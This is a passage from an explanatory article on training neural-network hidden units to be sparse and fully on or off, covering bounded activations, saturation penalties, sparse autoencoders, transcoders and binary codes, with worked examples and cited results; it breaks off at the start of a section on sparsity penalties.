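# Training hidden units to switch fully on or off: activation bounds, sparsity penalties and interpretable features

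## What makes a hidden unit sparse, and what makes it decisive?

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, into an output by computing many intermediate numbers, called hidden units. A large language model computes thousands of them in every layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). Nobody chooses what each unit stands for. Training adjusts the network's weights until the outputs are good, and the units end up with whatever roles help. Interpretability researchers try to work out those roles afterwards. This is easier when a unit is off for most inputs and clearly on for the rest, because a person can then collect the inputs that switch it on and look for what they have in common.

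Researchers have tried many ways of training hidden units to be both sparse, meaning rarely on, and decisive, meaning firmly on or off. A training method can produce either property without the other.

### From weighted sum to activation

A unit produces its output in two steps. It multiplies each number $x_i$ it receives by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results and adds a constant $b$, which gives the pre-activation $z = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$. A fixed activation function then turns $z$ into the unit's output, its activation $a$. Three such functions matter most here:

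- ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, which replaces negative values by zero and leaves positive ones alone;
- the sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1;
- the clipped linear function, $\min(1, \max(0, z))$, a straight ramp with a floor at 0 and a ceiling at 1.

Pre-activations of −2, 0.5 and 3 become 0, 0.5 and 3 under ReLU, 0.12, 0.62 and 0.95 under the sigmoid, and 0, 0.5 and 1 under the clipped linear function. If the last pre-activation rises from 3 to 10, the ReLU output also rises to 10, while the clipped output stays at 1 and the sigmoid output barely changes. A function saturates where it is flat or almost flat, so a small change in input has little or no effect on the output. ReLU saturates only on the low side, so it has a definite "off" state but no definite "on" state. The sigmoid and clipped linear functions have both, and a saturation penalty can push a unit towards one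 of these states by adding to the training loss when its output is on the slope between them.

The word "neuron" has a narrower use than "unit". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses it only for the coordinates of a layer that the architecture singles out, typically because an activation function acts on each coordinate separately. Any other direction in the layer is a mixture of neurons.

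When people say that a unit "detects" something, they are making a claim about both what activates it and how the rest of the network uses its output. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code with nearly all weights held at zero, then traced how one of them closes a string with the right quotation mark. One neuron near the input, which they call a quote detector, is positive on an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, uses the detector to locate the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, ask for a description of the inputs that activate a unit, which should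 hold up on diverse data, and an account of the unit's downstream effects that agrees with the description. The first requirement is not always met. When Gao and colleagues looked at the parts of their circuits across all of the training text, some kept exactly one meaning and others did not.

### Units with several meanings

A monosemantic unit responds to one describable thing, and a polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues studied a small language model in which a single neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. No short description covers all four, and you can't tell which one is present just from seeing the neuron fire.

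A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of the input, such as being red) than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an example with three colours and two neurons. Red is represented as (1, 0), green as (−1/2, √3/2) and blue as (−1/2, −√3/2), so the three colours are evenly spaced around a circle. Every colour gives the first neuron a nonzero value, so that neuron is polysemantic.

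The colours can still be recovered if few of them occur together. We can read each one back by taking the product of the pair with that colour's arrow and applying ReLU, as Elhage and colleagues do in their toy networks. When only red is present, the three products are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and ReLU sets the two negative ones to zero, leaving only red. When red and green are both present, each comes back at half strength. When all three are present, the arrows cancel and nothing comes back. Sharing the pair therefore causes little error for features that are rarely present and much more for common ones. Elhage and colleagues found the same tradeoff in trained networks. Given five features and two dimensions, a network represented only the two most important features when all were usually present, and represented more once they became rare.

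Polysemanticity is an observed property of units, and superposition is one hypothesis about its cause, although people often use the words interchangeably. If a network represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must represent more than one feature. But *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) points out that neurons can also mix features when there are enough neurons but the features don't align with individual ones, or when training happens to leave them mixed. Bricken and colleagues constructed a case in which a single on/off neuron does better by representing two features than one.

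### Measuring how often and how firmly

The firing rate $p$, the share of inputs on which a unit is active, measures that unit's sparsity. With ReLU or the clipped linear function, "active" can mean above zero, but a sigmoid never reaches zero, so we have to choose a threshold. Neuroscientists have to choose one too. *Two-population model for MTL neurons* (2014) defines a cell's sparsity as the fraction of stimuli that draw a response, where the experimenter chooses the threshold for a response. That definition fits cells that are mostly quiet and occasionally very active, such as certain songbird cells that fire at fixed points in the song. It fits the bird's interneurons less well because they fire at many different levels through much of the song.

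"Sparse" can also describe a layer in which only a few units are active on any one input. *Towards Understanding Sparse Filtering* (2016) calls this population sparsity and calls the per-unit property lifetime sparsity. The average firing rate across a layer's units equals the average share of units active per input, but individual units can still fire at very different rates. For example, a layer of 1,000 units with exactly 20 active on every input has an average firing rate of 2%, even if the same 20 units are always on and the other 980 never fire. Sparse filtering, a method for learning features, guards against this by also requiring all units to have roughly the same total activation.

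Decisiveness needs its own measure. For an activation $a$ between 0 and 1, a convenient one is the mean of $4a(1-a)$ over inputs. The expression is 0 when $a$ is 0 or 1 and peaks at 1 when $a$ is 0.5, so a low mean indicates a decisive unit.

The formula comes from engineering design, where software decides which parts of a beam should be solid. It gives each small element a density between 0 and 1, but a workshop can only make an element solid or leave it empty. *Gaussian Ensemble Topology (GET)* (2025) uses the mean of $4\rho(1-\rho)$ over the densities $\rho$ as its "measure of non-discreteness". One beam design scored 10.10%, and rounding its intermediate densities to 0 or 1 raised its volume from 0.3992 to 0.4485 of the available space, well over the limit of 0.4. For a version that scored 0.24%, rounding raised the volume only from 0.4000 to 0.4007. By analogy, the further a hidden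 unit's activations are from 0 and 1, the more rounding them can disturb whatever depends on them.

Here are four invented units, each with its activations on the same eight inputs. "Active" means above zero.

| Unit | Activations on inputs 1 to 8 | Firing rate $p$ | Mean of $4a(1-a)$, all inputs | Mean of $4a(1-a)$, active inputs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, graded | 0, 0, 0.6, 0, 0, 0, 0.4, 0 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.96 |
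| Common, binary | 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Rare, binary | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Common, graded | 0.5, 0.3, 0.7, 0.4, 0.6, 0.2, 0.8, 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The rare, graded unit is nearly as undecided as a unit can be whenever it fires, but its six zeros bring its score over all inputs down to 0.24, which looks fairly decisive. If "off" means exactly zero, the mean over all inputs can never exceed $p$, so a unit that fires on one token in a thousand scores at most 0.001, however graded its responses are. A method that only makes units fire less often will therefore also appear to make them more decisive. The last column corrects for this by leaving out the inputs on which the unit is off.

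A graded unit's firing rate also depends on the threshold for counting it as active. If the threshold moves from 0 to 0.5, the firing rate of the rare, graded unit drops from 0.25 to 0.125, and that of the common, graded unit drops from 1.00 to 0.375. The two binary units keep their firing rates at any threshold between 0 and 1. A perfect decisiveness score isn't enough to make a unit useful, because a unit stuck at 0 or at 1 is completely decisive but carries no information about the input.

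Some training methods use entropy instead, but entropy measures decisiveness only if it is computed on each input and then averaged. If we treat an activation as the probability $q$ that the unit is on, its entropy, $-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$, is 1 bit at $q=0.5$ and falls to 0 at either extreme. The common, binary unit and the common, graded unit both have an average activation of 0.5, so the entropy of the average activation is 1 bit for both. The average entropy per input is 0 for the binary unit and 0.89 bits for the graded one.

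To train networks that sort data into clusters, Hu, Miyato and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Discrete Representations via Information Maximizing Self-Augmented Training*, raise the entropy of the average output, which evens out the cluster sizes, and lower the average entropy per input, which makes each assignment unambiguous. They credit this observation to earlier work by Bridle and colleagues. The difference between the two entropies is the mutual information between input and output, which is zero for a unit stuck at one value. The entropy of an on/off unit's average output is highest when the unit is on for half of all inputs, so training units that are rarely on requires a different balance from the one Hu and colleagues use.

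The quadratic measure splits the same way. If $m$ is a unit's average activation, the mean of $4a(1-a)$ equals $4m(1-m)$ minus four times the variance of $a$. For a given average, a unit therefore becomes more decisive only if the variance of its activation increases.

The literature sometimes treats sparsity and decisiveness as one property. *No more meta-parameter tuning in unsupervised sparse feature learning* (2014) defines "strong lifetime sparsity" as having no values between two fixed extremes and having every unit active on an equal number of inputs. A layer whose units are each on for exactly half of the inputs and off for the rest would meet that definition. Units are rarely active because of a separate condition in the same paper, that only one unit may be active per input.

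### Why anyone wants these properties

The case for decisive units is that a condition can describe them completely. "On when the text is Korean" is either right or wrong about a binary unit on each input. For a graded unit, Gao and colleagues note that one must show not only that the unit fires if and only if a concept is present, but also why it fired as strongly as it did, or claim that the strength has no significance. They draw on a strict test of that last claim, which requires that any two values with supposedly the same meaning be interchangeable without harming the network's performance. A binary unit has only one "on" value, so there is no variation in strength to explain.

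Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) argue in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* that many of the features interpretability researchers extract make sense only at high activation strengths, which is also where tests of them often concentrate. Uninterpretable information in the exact activation values could therefore go unnoticed.

A graded unit can still be easy to understand. One unit in the Python models takes three meaningful values, one each for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a list within a list. Forcing it to 0 or 1 would erase a distinction that the network uses.

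The argument for units that rarely turn on is that they do so under narrow conditions. A unit that is on for half of all tokens needs a description that fits half of all text, which will be vague or very long. Learning that it is on halves the possibilities, which gives 1 bit of information, while learning that a unit with a firing rate of 1 in 1,024 is on gives 10 bits. But a narrow condition can still have more than one meaning. "Korean text or an HTTP request" may also be a rare condition, but it combines two concepts. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) defines an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. This definition doesn't include rarity. Rarity makes such a concept easier to look for, which is a weaker benefit than people sometimes assume.

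### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Because a network's own neurons are so often polysemantic, researchers commonly train a second network and study its units instead. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes the vector $\mathbf{x}$ of activations at some point in the original model and tries to rebuild it from a few active units out of many. In the form that Bricken and colleagues use, the encoder and decoder are

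$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}})+\mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

Each entry of $\mathbf{f}$ is one unit's activation, and the matching column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction the unit adds to the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. Here "feature" means the unit together with its direction, whereas in the toy models it means a property of the input. Training reduces the squared difference between $\mathbf{x}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. Either an L1 penalty on the size of the activations or a top-k rule, which keeps only the largest few, holds most of $\mathbf{f}$ at zero. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into anywhere from 512 to 131,072 features.

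A transcoder has almost the same form and a different target. It receives the input $\mathbf{x}$ of a component, usually an MLP (the part of each layer that contains the neurons), and learns to predict the component's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write it as

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(\mathbf{x}) = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}},$$

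where $\mathbf{z}$ is now the vector of feature activations, and they train it to minimise $\|\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x})-\mathrm{TC}(\mathbf{x})\|^2+\lambda\|\mathbf{z}\|_1$, with $\lambda$ setting the price of activity. An SAE describes what information is present at one point, whereas a transcoder approximates the computation between two points. One of their features, in the first layer of the language model GPT-2 small, responds most directly to word pieces such as "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", the endings of mainly Polish surnames. When they rated 50 features of each kind without knowing which was which, they found 41 of the transcoder's interpretable and 38 of the SAE's, too small a gap to rank the two. Later versions are much larger: *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoders with 163,840 features each, and also describes a cross-layer variant that predicts contributions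 to the outputs of all later MLPs.

In the table's terms, an ordinary SAE or transcoder feature is rare and graded. An L1 penalty or top-k rule keeps it off most of the time, and ReLU sets no upper limit on its activation.

Recent evidence also weakens the contrast between polysemantic neurons and clean features. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 publicly available transcoders and found many features whose input and output directions both line up with a single neuron of the original model. In late layers, such features account for about half of all feature activity. Neurons looked polysemantic in examples drawn from their whole range of activation, but at their strongest activations they were about as interpretable as transcoder features. In one layer of the language model Gemma 3 4B, the matching features typically fired about a third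 as often as their neurons, on a subset of the same contexts. For these neurons, at least, how polysemantic they look depends partly on how weak an activation counts as "on".

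## How do bounded activation functions push units to fully on or off?

An upper bound on activation gives a hidden unit a definite "on" state, but the trained unit may never reach it. A unit with a sigmoid or clipped linear activation can stay on the slope between the two flat parts for every input, where it behaves much like an unbounded unit. Methods for making units switch fully on or off therefore add something to the bound, usually a penalty for being on the slope or a reward for making the slope steeper.

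### Why a bound alone is not enough

The problem is easiest to see in an autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild its input from the activations of a hidden layer. *Autoencoders reloaded* (Bourlard and Kabil, 2022) revisits a 1988 proof by Bourlard and Kamp about autoencoders with one hidden layer, fewer hidden units than inputs, a linear output and a squared-error loss. Even with sigmoid hidden units, these networks can't rebuild their inputs better than principal component analysis (PCA), a linear method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most. To match PCA, the network has to keep its hidden units away from the sigmoid's flat parts. Near zero the sigmoid is almost a straight line, $1/2 + z/4$. The encoder weights can shrink until every pre-activation falls in that region, and the decoder weights can grow to compensate.

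If a sigmoid unit's pre-activation always lies between −0.1 and 0.1, its activation lies between 0.475 and 0.525. Subtracting 0.5 and multiplying by 4 recovers the pre-activation with an error below 0.0001, so the decoder loses almost no information. But the unit's mean $4a(1-a)$ is above 0.997, close to the least decisive score possible, which is 1.

Bourlard and Kabil tested the theory on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with 50 hidden units. The reconstruction error was 9.14 for PCA and 9.11 for the sigmoid autoencoders. On a harder speech dataset, the sigmoid autoencoders did much worse than PCA, with an error of 0.05 against 0.0015. Training therefore doesn't always find the linear solution, even though the reconstruction loss pushes it in that direction.

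A classifier can avoid the effect of the upper bound in a similar way. Wu, Lin and Tang (2015), in *Adjustable Bounded Rectifiers*, argue that units bounded between 0 and 1 can reproduce any ReLU network if their slopes are shallow enough. Their construction mistakenly keeps negative pre-activations on the sloped part of the function, where ReLU would set them to zero, so it reproduces a linear network instead. Changing the bias fixes this. If $M$ is the largest pre-activation that a ReLU unit receives on the data, then $z/M$ never exceeds 1 there, so the upper bound has no effect and $\min(1, \max(0, z/M))$ equals the ReLU output divided by $M$. The next layer can multiply its weights by $M$ to compensate.

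One early remedy was to add noise to the pre-activations. In *Semantic Hashing* (2007), Salakhutdinov and Hinton trained an autoencoder to turn documents into short codes of 0s and 1s, so that a computer could look up similar documents by their codes. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 4 to each code unit's pre-activation. Noise of that size changes the sign of a pre-activation of 1 about 40% of the time, but the sign of a pre-activation of 12 only about 0.1% of the time. The code units could therefore carry information reliably only if their pre-activations were large and negative for some documents and large and positive for others. After training, the activations of 128 code units on a collection of newsgroup posts clustered near 0 and 1.

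### Penalising distance from the flat parts

Goroshin and LeCun (2013), in *Saturating Auto-Encoders*, add a penalty that depends on the shape of the activation function. If $S$ is the set of pre-activations at which the function $f$ is flat, the penalty for a pre-activation $z$ is its distance to the nearest point of $S$:

$$f_c(z) = \inf_{z' \in S} |z - z'|.$$

For each input $\mathbf{x}$ with reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, training minimises

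$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \alpha \sum_i f_c(z_i),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty and the sum runs over the hidden units.

ReLU is flat below zero, so the distance from a pre-activation $z$ to the flat region is 0 when $z$ is negative and $z$ when it is positive. This distance equals the unit's activation, so summing it over units gives the L1 penalty of an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The "shrink" function, which outputs zero in a band around zero and is linear on either side, also gives an L1 penalty. The clipped linear function, which Goroshin and LeCun call saturated-linear, is flat at both ends. If its sloped part runs from $z=0$ to $z=1$, the penalty is the smaller of $z$ and $1-z$ in that range and zero elsewhere.

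| Pre-activation | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty with ReLU | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Penalty with the clipped linear function | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |

With ReLU, the penalty is largest for strongly active units and falls only as a unit moves towards off. With the clipped function, the penalty pushes pre-activations below 0.5 down and those above 0.5 up. This push is equally strong anywhere on the ramp and stops once the unit reaches a flat part.

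On the ramp the activation equals the pre-activation, so the clipped penalty is also $\min(a, 1-a)$. This formula predates the saturating autoencoder. Kamada and Ichimura (2018), in *Fine Tuning Method by using Knowledge Acquisition from Deep Belief Network*, trace it to Masumi Ishikawa's work in the 1990s, which used it to make networks readable. Ishikawa and Zhang (1996), in *Rule extraction by a structural learning of neural networks*, call the technique "hidden units clarification". Once a unit outputs only 0 or 1, its incoming weights define a boundary that divides the inputs into two groups, and logical combinations of these boundaries give rules. Three rules classified 148 of 150 irises by species, and four rules accounted for all 215 cases in a thyroid diagnosis task. But Ishikawa and Zhang also limited the number of connections into each hidden unit, choosing the limit that best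 balanced error against complexity. Without such a limit, a binary unit could have hundreds of incoming weights, and its boundary could not be written as a short rule.

Goroshin and LeCun instead wanted an autoencoder that reconstructs inputs well only if they resemble the training data. When a unit is on a flat part of its activation function, small changes to the input do not change its output. If an input moves away from the data in a direction that changes no unit's output, its reconstruction stays the same, so the error grows. In a two-dimensional example with ten shrink units, the penalty reduced the area in which the autoencoder reconstructed inputs well, but reconstruction stayed good along the curve where the training points lay.

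### Why the pressure has to rise gradually

The flat parts of the activation function that hold a unit fully on or off also make it hard to train. Training computes each weight change by multiplying slopes backwards through the network, and the slope on a flat part is zero, so the reconstruction error can't correct a unit on inputs that saturate it. If the penalty were strong from the start, many units would saturate before learning anything and stay close to their random initial weights.

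Goroshin and LeCun raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, training for 30 passes through the data at each value and starting each stage from the previous stage's weights. In *HashNet*, Cao, Long and colleagues (2017) similarly raised the slope of the activation function in stages, instead of the weight of a penalty. Their image-search network uses $\tanh(\beta z)$, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1 that approaches a hard step as $\beta$ grows. They trained the network with $\beta = 1$ until it converged, then repeatedly raised $\beta$ and continued training from the same weights, and found that about ten stages were enough.

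*A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations* (2026) shows that making a sigmoid too steep can reduce accuracy. It compares several activation functions on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and counts the share of outputs that are near-binary, meaning above 0.99 or below 0.01. With a sigmoid steepness of 10, only 3.9% of outputs were near-binary, and the network classified 95.5% of images correctly. A steepness of 100 gave 73.3% near-binary outputs and almost the same accuracy, 95.3%. At 1,000, 99.7% of outputs were near-binary, but accuracy fell to 79.3%. The paper's new activation function reached 98.4% near-binary outputs with 96.1% accuracy, so the loss comes from the difficulty of training a very steep sigmoid, not from near-binary outputs themselves.

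### The weight-scaling loophole

A unit can reduce its saturation penalty without learning anything new. If a clipped linear unit's pre-activations are spread evenly over the ramp from 0 to 1, its average penalty is 0.25. Multiplying its incoming weights by 10, and adjusting its bias to keep the middle of the ramp in place, leaves only the middle tenth of the inputs on the ramp and cuts the average penalty to 0.025. The unit still measures the same property of the input but switches more abruptly between off and on.

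Goroshin and LeCun saw this happen in a small example with two clipped linear units and separate encoder and decoder weights. The encoder weights grew, which narrowed the range of inputs on the ramp. In their image experiments with this function, they used tied weights, where the decoder reuses the encoder's weights. Multiplying those weights by 10 also makes the unit contribute ten times as much to the reconstruction, so the reconstruction error rises and the shortcut no longer helps.

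ReLU and shrink units have the opposite loophole. Shrinking the encoder weights makes the activations smaller, which lowers an L1 penalty, and larger decoder weights can compensate. To prevent this, Goroshin and LeCun repeatedly rescaled each unit's decoder weights to a fixed length in those autoencoders.

The older contractive autoencoder avoids the scaling-up loophole by penalising, for each unit, the squared slope of the activation function multiplied by the squared size of the incoming weights. In the example above, the tenfold scaling cuts the share of inputs on the ramp by a factor of 10 but multiplies the squared weights by 100, so the average penalty rises tenfold.

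### From pixels to edges to a horse

Without a penalty, the clipped linear autoencoder learned to copy its input. Each unit encoded the values of a small group of neighbouring pixels using the linear part of its activation function, and the decoder reconstructed the pixels from the units' outputs.

On a version of MNIST in which every pixel is either black or white, adding the penalty changed nothing. If each unit copies one pixel, the reconstruction is perfect, and the penalty is zero because every unit is already at 0 or 1. Training then has nothing left to improve. A code can therefore be completely binary and still describe an image only as a list of pixels.

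Natural images have intermediate brightness levels, so units that copy pixels stay on the sloped part of their activation function. On CIFAR-10, Goroshin and LeCun tracked how each unit's filter (its pattern of incoming weights) changed as they raised the penalty weight $\alpha$. Because the weights were tied, a unit could not reach large activations by scaling them up, so its filter had to match more of the image. One filter changed from a single-pixel pattern at $\alpha = 0.1$ to a localised edge at $\alpha = 0.5$. Another changed from a localised edge at $\alpha = 0.5$ to a template of a horse by $\alpha = 1$.

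The sequence is striking, but it shows only two filters, which were picked out for display. Goroshin and LeCun give no reconstruction errors or classification accuracies for these autoencoders, and they left it to later work to test whether the features are useful. A filter that looks like a horse also doesn't establish that the unit detects horses, because the unit computes a weighted sum of pixels and would switch on for anything with a similar arrangement of light and dark.

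### Rewarding a steeper slope

Wu and colleagues turned weight scaling into the method itself. Their activation function is

$$f(y) = \min(\max(ky + 0.5,\ 0),\ 1),$$

where $y$ is the weighted sum and $k$ is a slope that the network learns. In an image network, units that apply the same weights at different positions share one slope. The slope adds no new abilities, because multiplying the incoming weights and bias by $k$ would have the same effect. Wu and colleagues add $-\log|k|$ to the training loss, which rewards the growth that Goroshin and LeCun's tied weights discourage. The push on $k$ has strength $1/k$, so it is strong at first and fades as the slope gets steeper. They also tried $1/|k|$ and $1/k^2$, and neither worked better.

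Suppose $y$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An input lands on the ramp when $y$ is between $-0.5/k$ and $0.5/k$.

| Slope $k$ | Inputs on the ramp | Inputs with output above 0.5 | Mean of $4a(1-a)$ | $-\log k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 50% | 0.26 | 0 |
| 5 | 8% | 50% | 0.05 | −1.61 |
| 50 | 0.8% | 50% | 0.005 | −3.91 |

The unit becomes about 50 times as decisive, but its output stays above 0.5 for half of all inputs. To make it fire on only 5% of inputs, training would have to lower $y$ by about 1.64 through the bias, which the slope reward does not encourage.

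The classification error can counteract the push toward a steeper slope, but its influence weakens as the slope $k$ grows, because only inputs on the ramp contribute to its gradient with respect to $k$, and fewer inputs fall there. Wu and colleagues therefore trained in two phases. In the first, they rewarded steep slopes only weakly so that training would focus on accuracy, and 70–90% of activations still became binary. In the second, a much stronger reward pushed most of the remaining activations to 0 or 1. Finally, they replaced every ramp with a hard step, so the finished network used only 0 and 1.

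### What binary activations did to accuracy

For comparison, Wu and colleagues rounded the activations of ordinary trained ReLU networks, changing positive values to 1 and leaving zeros alone. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives the percentage of images each network classified correctly. "Before rounding" refers to the bounded network at the end of the second phase.

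| Binary layers and dataset | ReLU network | ReLU network, rounded | Bounded network, before rounding | Bounded network, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer, MNIST | 99.11 | 95.38 | 99.22 | 99.22 |
| Last hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 75.40 | 38.04 | 75.96 | 75.76 |
| Last hidden layer, ImageNet | 56.66 | 53.67 | 56.23 | 56.13 |
| All hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 75.40 | 18.15 | 73.77 | 72.14 |
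| All hidden layers, ImageNet | 55.10 | 0.1 | – | 43.33 |
| All hidden layers, double width, CIFAR-10 | – | – | 77.25 | 75.71 |
| All hidden layers, double width, ImageNet | – | – | 54.07 | 49.51 |

Making the bounded network's last hidden layer binary barely reduced its accuracy. Rounded ReLU networks did worse, partly because their final classifiers had not been trained on binary inputs. Retraining those classifiers raised ReLU accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 38.04% to 62.39%, still well below the bounded network. On ImageNet, simple rounding lowered ReLU accuracy by only three points, so bounded units had less room to improve on it.

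Making the activations binary in every layer was harder. On ImageNet, simple rounding reduced the ReLU network's accuracy to chance, while the bounded network kept an accuracy of 43.33%, about twelve points below the original. Wu and colleagues made more and more layers of their ImageNet network binary. Accuracy did not fall when they converted two of the middle layers and the last hidden layer, but it did for others. Later layers cannot recover information that an early layer discards.

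The second phase mattered most in these fully binary networks. After the first phase, rounding all layers of the CIFAR-10 network cut its accuracy from 75.35% to 61.87%. The second phase lowered the network's accuracy before rounding by 1.6 points but raised its accuracy after rounding by about ten.

Cao and colleagues object to penalty-based methods because a penalty never fully removes the gap between the graded code and its rounded version. A gap remained here too, but its size varied a lot. The bounded network lost at most 0.2 points from rounding when only the last hidden layer was binary. With all layers binary, it lost 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and, in the double-width network, 4.6 points on ImageNet, as small errors passed from layer to layer.

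Doubling the width recovered much of the lost accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the wider binary network reached 76.22% after Wu and colleagues retrained its final classifier, slightly above the original ReLU network's 75.40%. But extra width helps graded networks too. The wide network scored 78.05% at the end of the first phase, before rounding, so binary activations still reduced accuracy at equal width. On ImageNet, the right class was among the network's five best guesses 78.35% of the time for the ReLU network, 68.85% for the binary one and 74.23% for the binary one at double width, so doubling recovered a little over half of the lost accuracy.

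Restricting the weights to −1 or +1 in every layer except the first reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 63.55%. Getting it back to 75.07% took a network four times as wide, with about 16 times as many weights.

The bounded units were also useful without a fully binary code. With a weak slope reward and longer training, the CIFAR-10 network reached 80.48% accuracy, five points above the ReLU network, which overfitted when trained for longer. Wu and colleagues suggest using the method to reduce overfitting even when binary activations aren't needed.

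### Naming units that are on almost half the time

In the last hidden layer of the ImageNet network, 58% of the activations were 0 and 42% were 1, so the code was binary but not sparse. About 1,700 of the layer's 4,096 units would be on for a typical image. The ordinary ReLU features were quite sparse, so the bounded units had learned a different code, not just a rounded version of the ReLU code.

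Wu and colleagues tried to name these broad units by computing how often images of each class switched each unit on. A class is "positive" for a unit if all its images switch the unit on, and "negative" if they all leave it off. The lists of positive and negative classes had an obvious meaning for some units. One unit separated animals from man-made objects, and another separated dogs from birds, fish and reptiles. The lists for other units made no apparent sense.

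Wu and colleagues then looked for visual patterns that the class labels might have missed. They picked one random image from each positive and negative class, divided it into segments, and deleted segments until the unit's output flipped. This left roughly the smallest part of the image that kept the unit in its original state. Binary outputs make the procedure simpler because a flip is a clear stopping point, while with a graded unit someone has to decide how large a drop in activation is enough to stop.

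Some of the patterns Wu and colleagues found were high-level, such as dogs, animals and car wheels, while others were textures, repeated elements or square shapes. One unit they labelled "wings" responded to butterflies and geese, but also to mushrooms, sailboats and mountains. These may share a wing-like outline, or someone looking at a handful of fragments may have found a word loose enough to fit them all. The paper's summary describes binary units as "usually associated with a meaningful interpretation", but the evidence is a few selected units, with no count of how many couldn't be named. Wu and colleagues didn't test whether the names predicted the units' behaviour on new images. The method is also least informative about classes in which only some images switch a unit on, and a good name would have to explain those too.

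A network whose units are easier to make binary may not be easier to understand. Gao and colleagues trained language models with very few nonzero weights, then replaced each unit's output with one of two levels. To choose a unit's levels, they tried thresholds a quarter, half and three quarters of the way between its lowest and highest activations, and took the average activation on each side. Allowing more nonzero weights, with the total number of parameters fixed, generally made units easier to replace in this way, but the circuits were easier to interpret with fewer nonzero weights. Some units that resisted the replacement were also understandable, such as ones whose values grow steadily through a text so that the model can pay more attention to recent words.

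### Penalties on the activation itself

Goroshin and LeCun's distance requires a function with completely flat parts, which a sigmoid doesn't have. They also consider penalising the function's slope at the current pre-activation. For a sigmoid that slope is $a(1-a)$, the same quantity that appears in the decisiveness measure. They prefer to penalise the average slope over a neighbourhood, because some functions have a flat spot too narrow to hold a unit in place, but they note that the simple slope may suit a sigmoid.

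Another common penalty is the activation's entropy on each input. The table compares three penalties, each scaled to equal 1 at an activation of 0.5.

| Activation | $2\min(a, 1-a)$ | $4a(1-a)$ | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The distance penalty pushes equally hard from every point on the ramp. The other two hardly push at all near 0.5 and push harder towards the ends, with entropy pushing hardest against the last small deviation from 0 or 1. A sigmoid multiplies each of these forces by its own slope before they reach the weights, so they all fade as the unit approaches 0 or 1, and the unit never quite reaches either.

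Yang, Lin and Chen (2015), in *Supervised Learning of Semantics-Preserving Hash via Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, used the quadratic version to produce binary codes for image search. They rewarded a large $(a-0.5)^2$ in a layer of sigmoid units, which is the same as penalising $a(1-a)$, since $a(1-a) = 1/4 - (a-0.5)^2$. On CIFAR-10 with 48 units, the penalty raised mean average precision, which is high when a search ranks images of the right class first, from 90.70% to 91.19%. The gain was small because training for classification had already produced activations that could be rounded with little loss. Raising the penalty to four or eight times its standard strength gave lower scores than one or two times.

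There is less evidence on entropy penalties. Wu and colleagues found that a per-unit entropy penalty generally worked, but that choosing its strength for each layer was tricky. Salakhutdinov and Hinton also tried one and report that noise worked better. Both papers mention these results only in passing, which is not enough evidence to rank the methods.

All three penalties treat 0 and 1 alike, so a unit stuck at either value minimises them. Yang and colleagues added a second term to balance the two states, and their search score rose again, to 91.45%. They intended each unit to be on for half of all images, but the term they added is the squared difference between 0.5 and the average activation across the layer's units on a single image. It therefore controls how many units are on per image, not how often each unit is on.

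## How do sparsity penalties keep most units off?

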